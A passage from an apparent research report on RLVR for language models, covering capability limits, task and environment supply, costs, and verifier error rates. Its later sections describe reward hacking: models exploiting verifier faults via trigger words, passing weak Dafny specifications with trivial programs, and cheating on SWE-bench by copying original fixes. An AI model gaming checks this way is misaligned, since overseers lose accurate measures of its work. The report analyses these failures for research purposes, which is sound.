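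*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compared base models with versions trained by ordinary RLVR, across several models and benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 in some cases and lowered it in others, leaving the average slightly below that of the base models. The paper reports that training on problems near the limit of a model's ability can expand what it solves. If so, Yue and colleagues' finding applies to a common training method, which developers may be able to avoid.

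Another way to keep a model exploring is to add random noise to its parameters while it generates attempts. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. With many attempts per problem (large k), the trained model beat one trained with standard GRPO, and its solutions were more varied. The simplest version of the method did worse at small k. Because the comparison is with another trained model, it is weaker evidence about whether training can go beyond the base model.

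The dispute also depends on what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so in a test with 256 attempts it will almost always appear unable to solve the problem. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will complete the solution 37% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

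This explanation fits evidence that training changes rather little inside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), which studies only arithmetic, finds that RLVR improved behaviour by changing which outputs the model is likely to produce, while its internal representations of arithmetic errors stayed much the same. The 13-number adapter that Morris and colleagues trained also suggests that the changes are small.

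The evidence suggests that RLVR mostly strengthens skills the base model already has, and that it can combine them into solutions the base model would almost never produce. Ordinary RLVR also makes the model less likely to use some rare but useful methods, and the choice of training problems affects how much. None of these experiments shows a model learning a skill for which the base model had no starting point.

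### How the limits on text come back

If reinforcement learning depends on skills from pre-training, a better base model can improve results far more than a longer run. Tan and colleagues trained models of different sizes with reinforcement learning until they stopped improving. The 7-billion-parameter base model reached a pass rate of 33.8%, and the 72-billion-parameter one reached 60.7%. According to their power law, the smaller model would need about 65,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the larger one. If the gains follow an S-shaped curve instead, it might never match it.

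A shortage of human text could therefore hold back reinforcement learning, even though the method produces its own training material. A developer short of good text gets a weaker base model. That model succeeds less often on hard tasks, so more groups of attempts end without a success, and the training run approaches a lower ceiling. Extra compute then brings the run closer to that ceiling.

It is less clear how tightly text limits the result. The Qwen comparison varied the number of parameters, which a developer can increase without finding more text, although Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the gains from doing so eventually run out. The difference between Llama and Qwen models of similar size suggests that pre-training matters in other ways too, but the two families differ in too many respects to attribute the difference to text alone. The most direct test would be to pre-train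 identical models on different amounts of text and give each the same reinforcement learning, but nobody has published such a test at large scale.

The strength of the link also depends on how far a model can get by combining steps. If reinforcement learning can only make the model more reliable at whole solutions it already finds, the base model's pass@k is close to a hard limit. If the model can learn to build long solutions from short steps, pre-training only has to supply the steps. Human text contains many such steps for mathematics and programming, but fewer for skills that people learn by practice and seldom write down, such as handling delicate laboratory equipment. A model may start with too few successes at those skills for any affordable amount of reinforcement learning to build on.

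## Can the supply of tasks grow with compute too?

In the earlier example, 10^26 FLOP was enough for 12.5 billion attempts, or 781 million groups of 16. A developer with 100,000 tasks, slightly more than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, would have to give the model each task about 7,800 times to use all that compute. R1-Zero went through its questions about four times. That much compute is useful only if the model can keep learning from the same tasks for far more than four passes, or if developers can get many more tasks.

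### How often a model can repeat a task

When a task is repeated in RLVR, the model writes new attempts and is trained on the verdicts on those, whereas a page of text repeated in pre-training has the same tokens each time. Tan and colleagues tested how repetition affects a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They divided their maths problems into smaller sets with the same mix of difficulty and trained on each set for the same number of steps, so a model with fewer problems saw each one more often. The failure rate on new problems hardly changed when each problem was used up to 25 times. It rose somewhat beyond that, and at 100 times the model was clearly overfitting.

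At 25 visits per task, the 10^26 FLOP budget would use up 31 million tasks, and even at 100 visits it would use up 7.8 million. These figures are rough, because the experiment covered one subject and one model size. Even without overfitting, repetition stops helping once the model solves a task every time, and the S-shaped curves that Khatri and colleagues measured came from a fixed set of problems.

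### Do larger collections help?

In small collections of tasks, the mix of difficulty can matter as much as the number of tasks. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 100, 200 or 500 questions about counting numbers, analysing graphs (networks of points and links), or tracking objects on a grid. They rated each question's difficulty by how many of ten language models answered it correctly. Some runs used only easy questions, and others used equal shares of easy, medium and hard ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on test questions of all difficulties.

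| Training questions | Before training | 100 questions | 200 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

In counting, 100 mixed questions worked as well as 500 easy ones, and in spatial reasoning they worked slightly better. With graphs, easy questions worked better at every size. Harder graphs need longer answers, and in the mixed runs the model gave no readable answer in about 70% of attempts, often because it hit the 2,048-token limit.

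The fall from 44.2% to 35.5% with more mixed counting questions doesn't show that extra tasks hurt performance. Every counting run had 300 steps, so a model trained on 500 questions saw each one less often, and its validation score was still rising when training stopped. Bauer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the data company Snorkel AI, also ran each combination only once, and with 200 test questions, chance can easily move a score by 3 or 4 points.

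In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested larger task collections for computer use, where a model operates software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. They trained the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks, with the same settings each time. With 12,000 tasks, the model began improving earlier, reached the highest score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and showed no sign of levelling off. With fewer tasks, it stayed closer to its starting score of 53%.

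This seems to conflict with the finding that training on a maths problem 25 times is nearly as good as training on 25 different problems. Computer-use tasks may differ more from one another than maths problems do, in which case a model loses more when some are missing. Wang and colleagues ran their largest experiments only once each, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Environments that get harder as the model improves

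A short program can generate as many tasks as a developer wants. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) hand-wrote 400 such programs, which they call environments. Each has a template for the question, a generator that fills it in at a chosen level of difficulty, and a verifier. In one environment, the model must sort a list of numbers, and higher levels have longer lists. Another generates a function and calculates its derivative, from which the model must find the original function. Differentiating takes a few mechanical rules, but reversing it can be very hard, so the program can set problems that it couldn't solve itself.

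Each environment starts at level 0 and has no maximum level. The training program draws tasks from a range of levels. Once the model has made enough attempts at the hardest level in the range and passed at least 90% of them, the program adds a harder level. When the range gets too wide, the program drops the easiest level.

Zeng and colleagues compared adjusting the difficulty range with keeping it fixed, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on sorting and on multiplication. With only the two easiest levels, the model mastered every task, and the share of groups that gave any training signal fell to zero. With levels up to 20 or 100, some groups still gave a signal, but far more of the tasks were at the wrong difficulty. Adjusting the range kept the share of useful groups highest.

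A developer could choose a good fixed range for one environment by trial and error, but doing so for hundreds is impractical. When the researchers trained on 256 environments together, the levels models reached by step 400 varied from 0 to 12. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all those levels but still gave worse results.

They also trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others they had not seen. Every model did better when trained on more environments. Since a single environment already provides unlimited tasks, the improvement must have come from variety.

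The most relevant test of whether new tasks can replace extra compute used a later version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from *ProRL*. Its developers had trained it on about 136,000 problems until it stopped improving, which took more than 20,000 hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. The table shows the average gain from two ways of continuing the training, measured across six benchmarks in maths, programming and logic.

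| Tasks for further training | H100 hours | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The original 136,000 problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |
| The 400 new environments | 1,100 | 3.37 points |

The new environments produced about 22 times as much improvement per chip-hour, even though Zeng and colleagues had designed them as exercises rather than as imitations of the benchmarks. Other researchers produced the first run, so the two runs differ in more than their tasks. New tasks may also bring quick early gains that soon fade. But the model clearly had not reached the limit of what reinforcement learning could teach it. At least part of its plateau came from exhausting its training problems, which more compute alone could not fix.

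In another comparison, both runs started from a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training on the 400 environments scored about 2 points higher than training on a collection of about 103,000 difficult maths problems, which had cost $138,000 and taken 127,000 GPU-hours to build. Zeng and colleagues describe their approach as far more cost-efficient, but they give no figure for their labour, which they call substantial.

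### What machines can make, and what people still supply

If people have to write environments by hand, the variety of environments won't grow with compute. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write them instead. The models had trouble producing clear questions, generators that made valid and varied problems, and verifiers that could handle unexpected answers. They also had trouble designing tasks that are hard to solve but simple to check.

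He and colleagues had more success generating many environments and discarding the bad ones. They began with about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling". A language model suggested some after seeing one problem from each category of two existing benchmarks. The researchers added others by hand and removed topics that fixed rules couldn't check.

For each keyword, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight environments. The same model judged whether each one could check answers without a reference solution, or set problems that were easy for a program but hard to do by hand. Environments that met neither condition got one revision. The researchers then kept only those where the pass rate fell as the difficulty level rose, which removed many that were trivial or impossible. This left 418 of roughly 800 environments.

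He and colleagues measured the value of variety by training a model on about 16,000 tasks drawn from 25, 100 or 400 environments. Its score on Big-Bench Hard rose from 65.9% before training to 71.2% with 25 environments, 69.9% with 100 and 75.2% with 400. The largest number was clearly best, but going from 25 to 100 didn't help. The researchers chose each set of environments at random, so the set of 25 may have been a lucky one.

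The machine-written environments add variety, but only within the range the keywords cover. Nearly all of the keywords describe puzzles, logic or algorithms, so running the process for longer would produce more kinds of puzzle but no chemistry or accounting tasks. Some of the keywords also came from Big-Bench Hard's categories, which may have made the gain on that benchmark larger than it would be on other benchmarks.

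DeepMind got tasks for AlphaProof by translating existing maths problems. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step, but few problems existed in that form. DeepMind trained a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language, and it produced about 80 million formal statements, since one problem can have many translations. A mistranslation does less damage than a wrong answer in a set of exam questions. Even if the formal statement doesn't match the original problem, it's still a definite mathematical claim that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and the program can still check the proof correctly.

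Most of the 80 million statements restate problems that people wrote, so translation increased the number of tasks far more than their variety. AlphaProof can also practise on variations of a problem it's trying to solve, which is useful for a competition but doesn't take it into new areas of mathematics.

A model can also set its own tasks. In Absolute Zero, a method Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, one language model writes and solves problems about short programs. It may have to predict what a program will output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the programs gives the right answers. The model gets a higher reward for setting a problem it seldom solves, but nothing for one it never solves, so the difficulty rises as it improves.

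This comes closest to AlphaZero's arrangement, because people supply only the rules and compute supplies both the tasks and the attempts. But all the problems concern short programs, and a model can earn the reward for difficulty by setting harder versions of similar problems. He and colleagues describe related work from 2025 in which language models set themselves tasks such as browsing the web, with success criteria written in code. This covers more kinds of activity, but the model has to write a correct verifier for each task. Zeng and colleagues decided against self-play because the model might produce faulty problems or verifiers.

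### Tasks from existing software

Programmers have already done much of the work of making coding tasks. When they fix a bug, they often add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A developer can restore the old version, ask a model to fix the bug, and use the test as the verifier.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, describes SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks built automatically. The process started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 30,000 public code repositories and kept those that came with new tests and a clear description of the problem. A language model wrote instructions for installing each program, and the process then ran the tests before and after the programmer's fix. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667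 coding tasks from GitHub, to train its V3.2 model.

A method called SWE-smith gets more tasks from each program by breaking code that works. It uses a language model to add subtle errors or undo past fixes, or it makes mechanical changes such as deleting a loop. A change becomes a task if it makes at least one existing test fail. This adds many tasks at little cost. But fixing a bug made by deleting a loop is simpler than much of what programmers do, and the variety of tasks still depends on programs and tests that people wrote.

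Even so, the extra tasks help. According to Wang and colleagues, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, another collection of tasks, both found that performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tasks and had not levelled off at tens of thousands. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in tasks adds about the same improvement.

Kourabi and Patel think demand for code is now high enough that companies buy failed startups just for their private repositories. A private codebase contains material that public collections lack, and a developer can take both real and artificial bugs from it.

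Wang and colleagues had language models build the software as well. One model researched a well-known web application and wrote a specification, another programmed a working copy, and a third clicked through it to look for faults. This produced 94 web applications, and the researchers added 16 existing desktop programs. They chose the web applications using a US government database of occupations and Anthropic's data on how people use AI, so the tasks cover far more kinds of office work than a list of puzzle keywords could.

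For each task, one model then set up the starting state and the correct final state of the application. A second model, which was given both states but not the code that had created them, wrote the scoring program. The program therefore had to check whether the task was complete rather than whether a particular procedure had been followed. A third model repeated the process until the scoring program could tell the two states apart. After further filtering, 32,112 tasks remained.

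Training on 10,858 of these tasks raised the 35-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a 397-billion-parameter model's score from 62.2% to 72.6%. The gains were smaller on WebArena, a benchmark that uses other websites: 3.7 and 2.0 points. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had also trained the models on successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these gains don't come from the new tasks alone.

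Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their claim that adding environments brings improvements that adding data alone can't. They trained the model to imitate Claude's successful attempts because reinforcement learning would have cost too much. With 3,000 examples, going from 10 applications to 80 brought a modest gain, while doubling the examples across the 80 applications brought a much larger one. They didn't try 6,000 examples from 10 applications, which would have shown whether the larger gain required more variety.

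This process comes closest to using compute to create new kinds of realistic tasks, since people mainly design the process and choose what to copy. But the copies leave out logins, slow networks and rare server failures. The final filter also kept only tasks that a stronger model could solve, so a frontier developer would need another way to tell very hard tasks from impossible ones.

### The market for human-built tasks

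AI developers also buy tasks that people have built. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, collected information from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. Several gave a typical price of $200 to $2,000 per task. Complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. An exclusive contract costs four or five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

Environments cost extra. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a copy of a website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One person told Barber and Denain that a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, costs around $300,000. A copy can support hundreds of tasks, and a developer can reuse it for later models.

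More than 35 companies now sell environments, according to Kourabi and Patel. Most have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. The experts who design the tasks often come through older data firms such as Surge and Mercor. Patel and AJ reported in 2025 that developers were recruiting people with science PhDs to write hard enough questions. Some developers have their own sources of varied tasks. Google can see how people use its documents and spreadsheets, and the coding company Cursor can build tasks from its users' work.

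Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay much more for each task. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. They assume that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, that a model makes 64 attempts at a task in each training run, and that developers use the task in five runs. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Grok 4's output at the time, the compute for one task costs $2,400. They argue that spending only $100 on the task itself would waste that compute.

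Erdil and colleagues' total of 320 attempts per task is reasonable, since 25 visits in groups of 16 would be 400. They use the selling price of computing time because the developer could have sold that time to customers, but this price is probably too high for a company using its own chips. At the chip prices assumed earlier in this report, the same attempts would cost about $700.

The essay is right that a bad task can waste far more money than it saved, but that doesn't mean developers should spend similar amounts on tasks and compute. The best split depends on how much more a model learns from an expensive task than from a cheap one, which the essay doesn't measure. The essay also predicts that developers will move away from computer-generated tasks because these lack variety. But Zeng and colleagues got good results from such tasks by adding more kinds of them, though their models were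 far smaller than frontier ones.

The essay predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard a few months later were lower. But total spending was rising quickly. In September 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

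Developers spend much more on chips and computing than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though this includes serving customers. If Anthropic spent as much on environments as it had discussed, a year of them cost about as much as ten days of compute at that rate.

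Human-made training data as a whole costs more than environments alone. *Feeding the machine*, an article about the data industry, reports rough estimates from investors and insiders that spending on this data exceeds $10 billion a year, with most of the money coming from about five companies. That would be a substantial expense even compared with compute, but the total includes much besides environments.

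The earlier 10^26 FLOP budget shows why task length matters so much to this comparison. At $2 per chip-hour, the compute would cost about $560 million. The table shows how many tasks that budget would use up at 25 visits each, and what those tasks would cost at the prices people gave Barber and Denain.

| Tokens per attempt | Tasks needed | Cost at $200 to $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 31 million | $6 billion to $63 billion |
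| 100,000 | 3.1 million | $630 million to $6.3 billion |
| 1 million | 310,000 | $63 million to $630 million |

Buying enough short tasks built by people would cost many times more than the compute, so developers need generators or other automatic methods. People could build enough million-token tasks for about the price of the compute or less. Long tasks may well cost more to build, and at $20,000 each the total would again be about $6 billion. But compute also becomes the larger expense if developers use the same tasks for several models.

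Current budgets could therefore pay for many more long tasks, but the people Barber and Denain interviewed said it was hard to increase production without lowering quality. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was not. Contractors may have a language model do the job for them, and hastily made copies of websites are often too buggy to use. Another founder said the company would earn more if it could make good tasks faster.

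Several interviewees wanted a new task to be easy enough that the model passes in at least 2% or 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. If the model never passes, the task may be impossible, so the seller needs a second expert to check this by solving it without seeing the answer. As models improve, more of the tasks still useful for training will need this check, and fewer people will be able to do it.

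## Which work can be checked automatically, and what if the verifier is wrong?

Developers can use RLVR only for work that a program can check. The program can err by rejecting a correct attempt (a false negative) or accepting an incorrect one (a false positive). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and concludes that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

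### Types of verifier

This table ranks the main kinds of verifier roughly from most to least reliable. The less reliable kinds can usually check a wider range of work.

| Verifier | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Maths and software written in a formal language | The formal statement may not match the intended problem |
| Exact answer | Questions with one short answer | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form and ignores the reasoning |
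| Test suite | Software | Covers only some inputs, or demands details the task didn't mention |
| Simulator | Games, robotics, engineering designs | A design may work only in the simulation |
| Measured outcome | Anything with a measurable result, such as sales or crop yields | Slow, and affected by luck |
| Model grader with a rubric | Almost any written work | Accepts work that looks good but is wrong |

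A proof checker such as Lean examines every step, so a proof that passes establishes the formal statement, but that statement may be faulty. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, including statements too weak to mean anything and statements that nobody could prove.

Programs that compare a maths answer with a reference almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of right ones. On general science questions, where the same answer can be phrased in many ways, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. The rate depends heavily on the checker's settings. Four versions of commonly used maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correct answers, each written in a different but equivalent form.

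Test suites more often make the opposite mistake, passing incorrect programs. When researchers increased the number of tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, 80-fold, the largest drops in measured pass rates ranged from 19% to 29%.

Language models used as graders also tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a collection of competition problems, one model grader accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. Having several models vote gives limited help because they make similar mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading models together were worth about two independent votes.

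Simulators and measured outcomes have no typical error rate. A simulator's reliability depends on what its designers left out. A measured outcome is real, but it may have little to do with the quality of the work. For example, a sales agent may win a contract because a competitor went bankrupt.

### When checking is easier than doing

Finding a proof can take a mathematician years, but the proof checker Lean can check it in seconds. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gap makes reinforcement learning scalable, since a compiler or proof checker stays just as accurate when the model improves. Forethought adds that experts can already set and check problems they couldn't solve themselves, so training doesn't have to stop at human level.

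The gap disappears or reverses for a lot of other work. Tests can show that a program works on the inputs somebody tried, but showing that no input can break it requires a formal proof. Max Tan notes in his MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), that published verification projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for each line of code. Stating the problem can also take a lot of work. In one well-known project, a team of expert mathematicians spent a month translating the statement of a single theorem into Lean.

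A consultant can write a business strategy in a week, but the company may need years to learn whether it works and will never know how the alternatives would have turned out. Reviewers of a scientific paper may have to repeat the experiment to be sure of the result. For work like this, an AI developer must either wait for the outcome or accept somebody's judgement.

### What random errors do to training

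Suppose that a wrong attempt passes with probability a and a right attempt fails with probability b, whatever the attempt contains. A right attempt then passes with probability 1 − b, so right attempts pass more often than wrong ones by

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a perfect verifier this difference is 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so only the difference matters, and errors shrink the expected training signal by the factor 1 − a − b. If a is 5% and b is 20%, the factor is 0.75. If the factor is zero, the verdicts are useless, and if it is negative, wrong attempts pass more often than right ones and training makes the model worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives this boundary at zero and reproduces it in programming experiments with artificial errors.

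The factor can look reassuring even when most accepted attempts are wrong. Take a hard task with a true success rate of 1%, and suppose the model makes 10,000 attempts:

- 100 are right, and 80 of those pass.
- 9,900 are wrong, and 495 of those pass.

Of the 575 accepted attempts, 495 (86%) are wrong. The verifier still helps, because 14% of the attempts it accepts are right, compared with 1% of all attempts. Training therefore moves the model in the right direction on average, but slowly. If attempts are sampled in groups of 16, the verifier would accept only wrong attempts in 49% of groups, and would accept at least one right attempt in only 12%. Updates from the misleading groups push in many directions and tend to cancel out, but only over many attempts.

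We can estimate how many. If p is the true success rate, the share of attempts that pass is q = a + (1 − a − b)p. To measure the right direction for an update as precisely as with a perfect verifier, a developer needs more attempts by a factor of roughly

q(1 − q) / [p(1 − p)(1 − a − b)²]

The terms q(1 − q) and p(1 − p) are the variances of the faulty and perfect verifiers' verdicts. The table uses the same error rates as before.

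| True success rate | Accepted attempts that are wrong | Attempts needed, relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 36% | 2.2 times |
| 1% | 86% | 10 times |
| 0.1% | 98% | 86 times |

A verifier that adds few attempts on medium tasks can therefore add many on hard ones, which already provide the least information per attempt. Nearly all the extra attempts come from false acceptances. If the verifier never accepted a wrong attempt but still rejected 20% of right ones, the multiple at a 1% success rate would be only 1.25. This is a good reason to prefer exact-answer checkers to model graders where both are possible.

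Models can learn even when the verifier makes many random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Even a model that only learns more slowly may never catch up if the developer has a fixed compute budget.

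### Correcting for errors

A developer who knows the error rates can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, start from this correction:

corrected reward = (verdict − a) / (1 − a − b)

With the same error rates, the corrected reward is 1.27 for a pass and −0.07 for a failure. Rewards then average exactly 1 for right attempts and exactly 0 for wrong ones. If a and b are large, the divisor is small and the corrected rewards vary widely, so the researchers also developed a version that needs only b. They estimated b during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

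With an ordinary rule-based maths checker, the correction raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model's average score on six benchmarks from 41.1% to 43.1%. Training the same model with a language model as the only judge gave 29.6%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with that kind of judge averaged 8.7%, down from 12.6% before training.

In another test, Cai and colleagues made the verifier's errors depend on how the model formatted its answer. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. The factor 1 − a − b was thus 0.75 or 0.35, and the simple theory predicts slower learning in both cases. But uncorrected training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the correction that needs only b raised it to 31.9%. The formula is evidently a poor guide when errors depend on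 what the model writes.

### Errors that the model can exploit

Errors of this kind are systematic. If attempts with some feature pass more often than they should, they get positive advantages, and training makes the feature more common. The update rule reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, even if the model has no intent to exploit it. Researchers call the result reward hacking, which means the model earns a high reward without doing the task as its designers intended.

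Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied faulty verifiers in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to a perfect one. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where they could check every verdict against the correct answer. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers written in one common format had a similar effect, because the model stopped using that format and then learned normally.

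Systematic false acceptances did much more damage. In one run, the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the rewards barely differed and the model stopped improving.

In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, and the outcome depended on the word. When it was a polite opening word, the model used it but mostly kept doing the arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A programming-related word led the model to write code and invent the output instead of calculating. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the perfect verifier.

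A low error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to the later rate, which rose as the model changed. Egashira and colleagues found that the size of the loss depended on how often the model used the word at first and how much advantage the word gave it. When the word worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

This explains why some studies of noisy verifiers reach more optimistic conclusions than others. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that programming models tolerated a fair amount of noise, but it generated new errors each time the model returned to a task. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't represent a verifier that keeps making the same errors.

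Real verifiers also have faults that models learn to exploit. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, a model trained against a language-model judge eventually gave the same empty phrase in 94% of its outputs. In another, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers. But not every fault causes a collapse. Weak programming tests raised one model's training reward by about 8 points while leaving its accuracy on new tasks almost unchanged, and the share of false acceptances didn't grow.

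Developers can strengthen a judge by training it on inputs that fooled it before. In one experiment this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, although a new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judge in 9% to 31% of cases. Nobody has shown that a single method works against random and exploitable errors together. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

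### A sound proof checker with weak specifications

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies it for every possible input, so it should be an unusually good verifier. Max Tan used Dafny to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 programming tasks.

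The reward was 1 for a program that Dafny verified, 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification, and 0 for anything else, including programs that changed the specification. On 265 tasks held back for testing, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Dafny must therefore have verified at least 53% of the programs, even if all the others received the partial credit of 0.1.

Some of these successes came from programs that passed without doing the intended work. In one task, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. Dafny correctly verified that both programs met their specifications, but the specifications didn't capture what the tasks were supposed to require.

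Tan then took a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and had a language model rate each for how well the specification matched the intended problem, how much of the answer it gave away, and how hard the task was. Only 1,149 passed the filter. Training on these raised the average reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but the reward later fell to 0.097. Tan got better results when the model could read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times. The share of programs that passed verification rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

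The drop from 58% to 31% doesn't show how much of the first result was spurious, because the filtered tasks were harder, the first figure included partial credit, and Tan inspected the outputs for only five test tasks. But the examples show that a reliable proof checker doesn't guarantee a reliable verifier, because someone still has to state the problem correctly.

### How common faulty tests are

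SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. Its developers built it in 2024 to replace an earlier set with more faults, and three experts reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks from this set that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries.

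OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original solution, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Even if all the unaudited tasks were sound, about 16% of the full set would be faulty. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, so the models must have seen them in training. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

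OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4% broken, and a separate group of engineers found 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, a narrower category that excludes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

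Over eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If OpenAI's estimates are right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would have scored between 66% and 73%. The best model must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% of the benchmark. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, remembered the original fix, or written an incomplete fix that passed weak tests. It may also have copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models did this.

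Developers build many training tasks from the same kind of software projects as these benchmarks, but they can't have six engineers review each of tens of thousands of tasks. Training sets therefore probably contain at least as many faults. An overly strict test either fails every attempt, which wastes compute, or rewards the model for guessing what the test's author had in mind. A weak test rewards the model for incomplete work.

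Cheating also makes it harder to measure progress. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's time horizon (the length of task the model could complete half the time) depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes overstates what the model can do, but counting them as failures may understate it, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

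### Grading work that has no right answer

Many kinds of work have no answer key or test suite. One way to extend RLVR to such work is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model check the answer against each criterion. A rubric for a medical question might include naming the likely cause and advising the patient to see a doctor within a day.

The grader can be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a weak grader gave credit for 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria that a panel of leading models judged unmet. These errors became more common as training went on. Among the medical criteria for which the model newly earned credit, the share it hadn't met rose from 39% to 65%.

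A stronger grader avoided this trend, but other judges that didn't see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts. The trained model had improved on the rubric's criteria but had become worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. A better grader can't fix that, and writing a complete rubric may be as hard as writing a good answer.

### Making tasks from ordinary text

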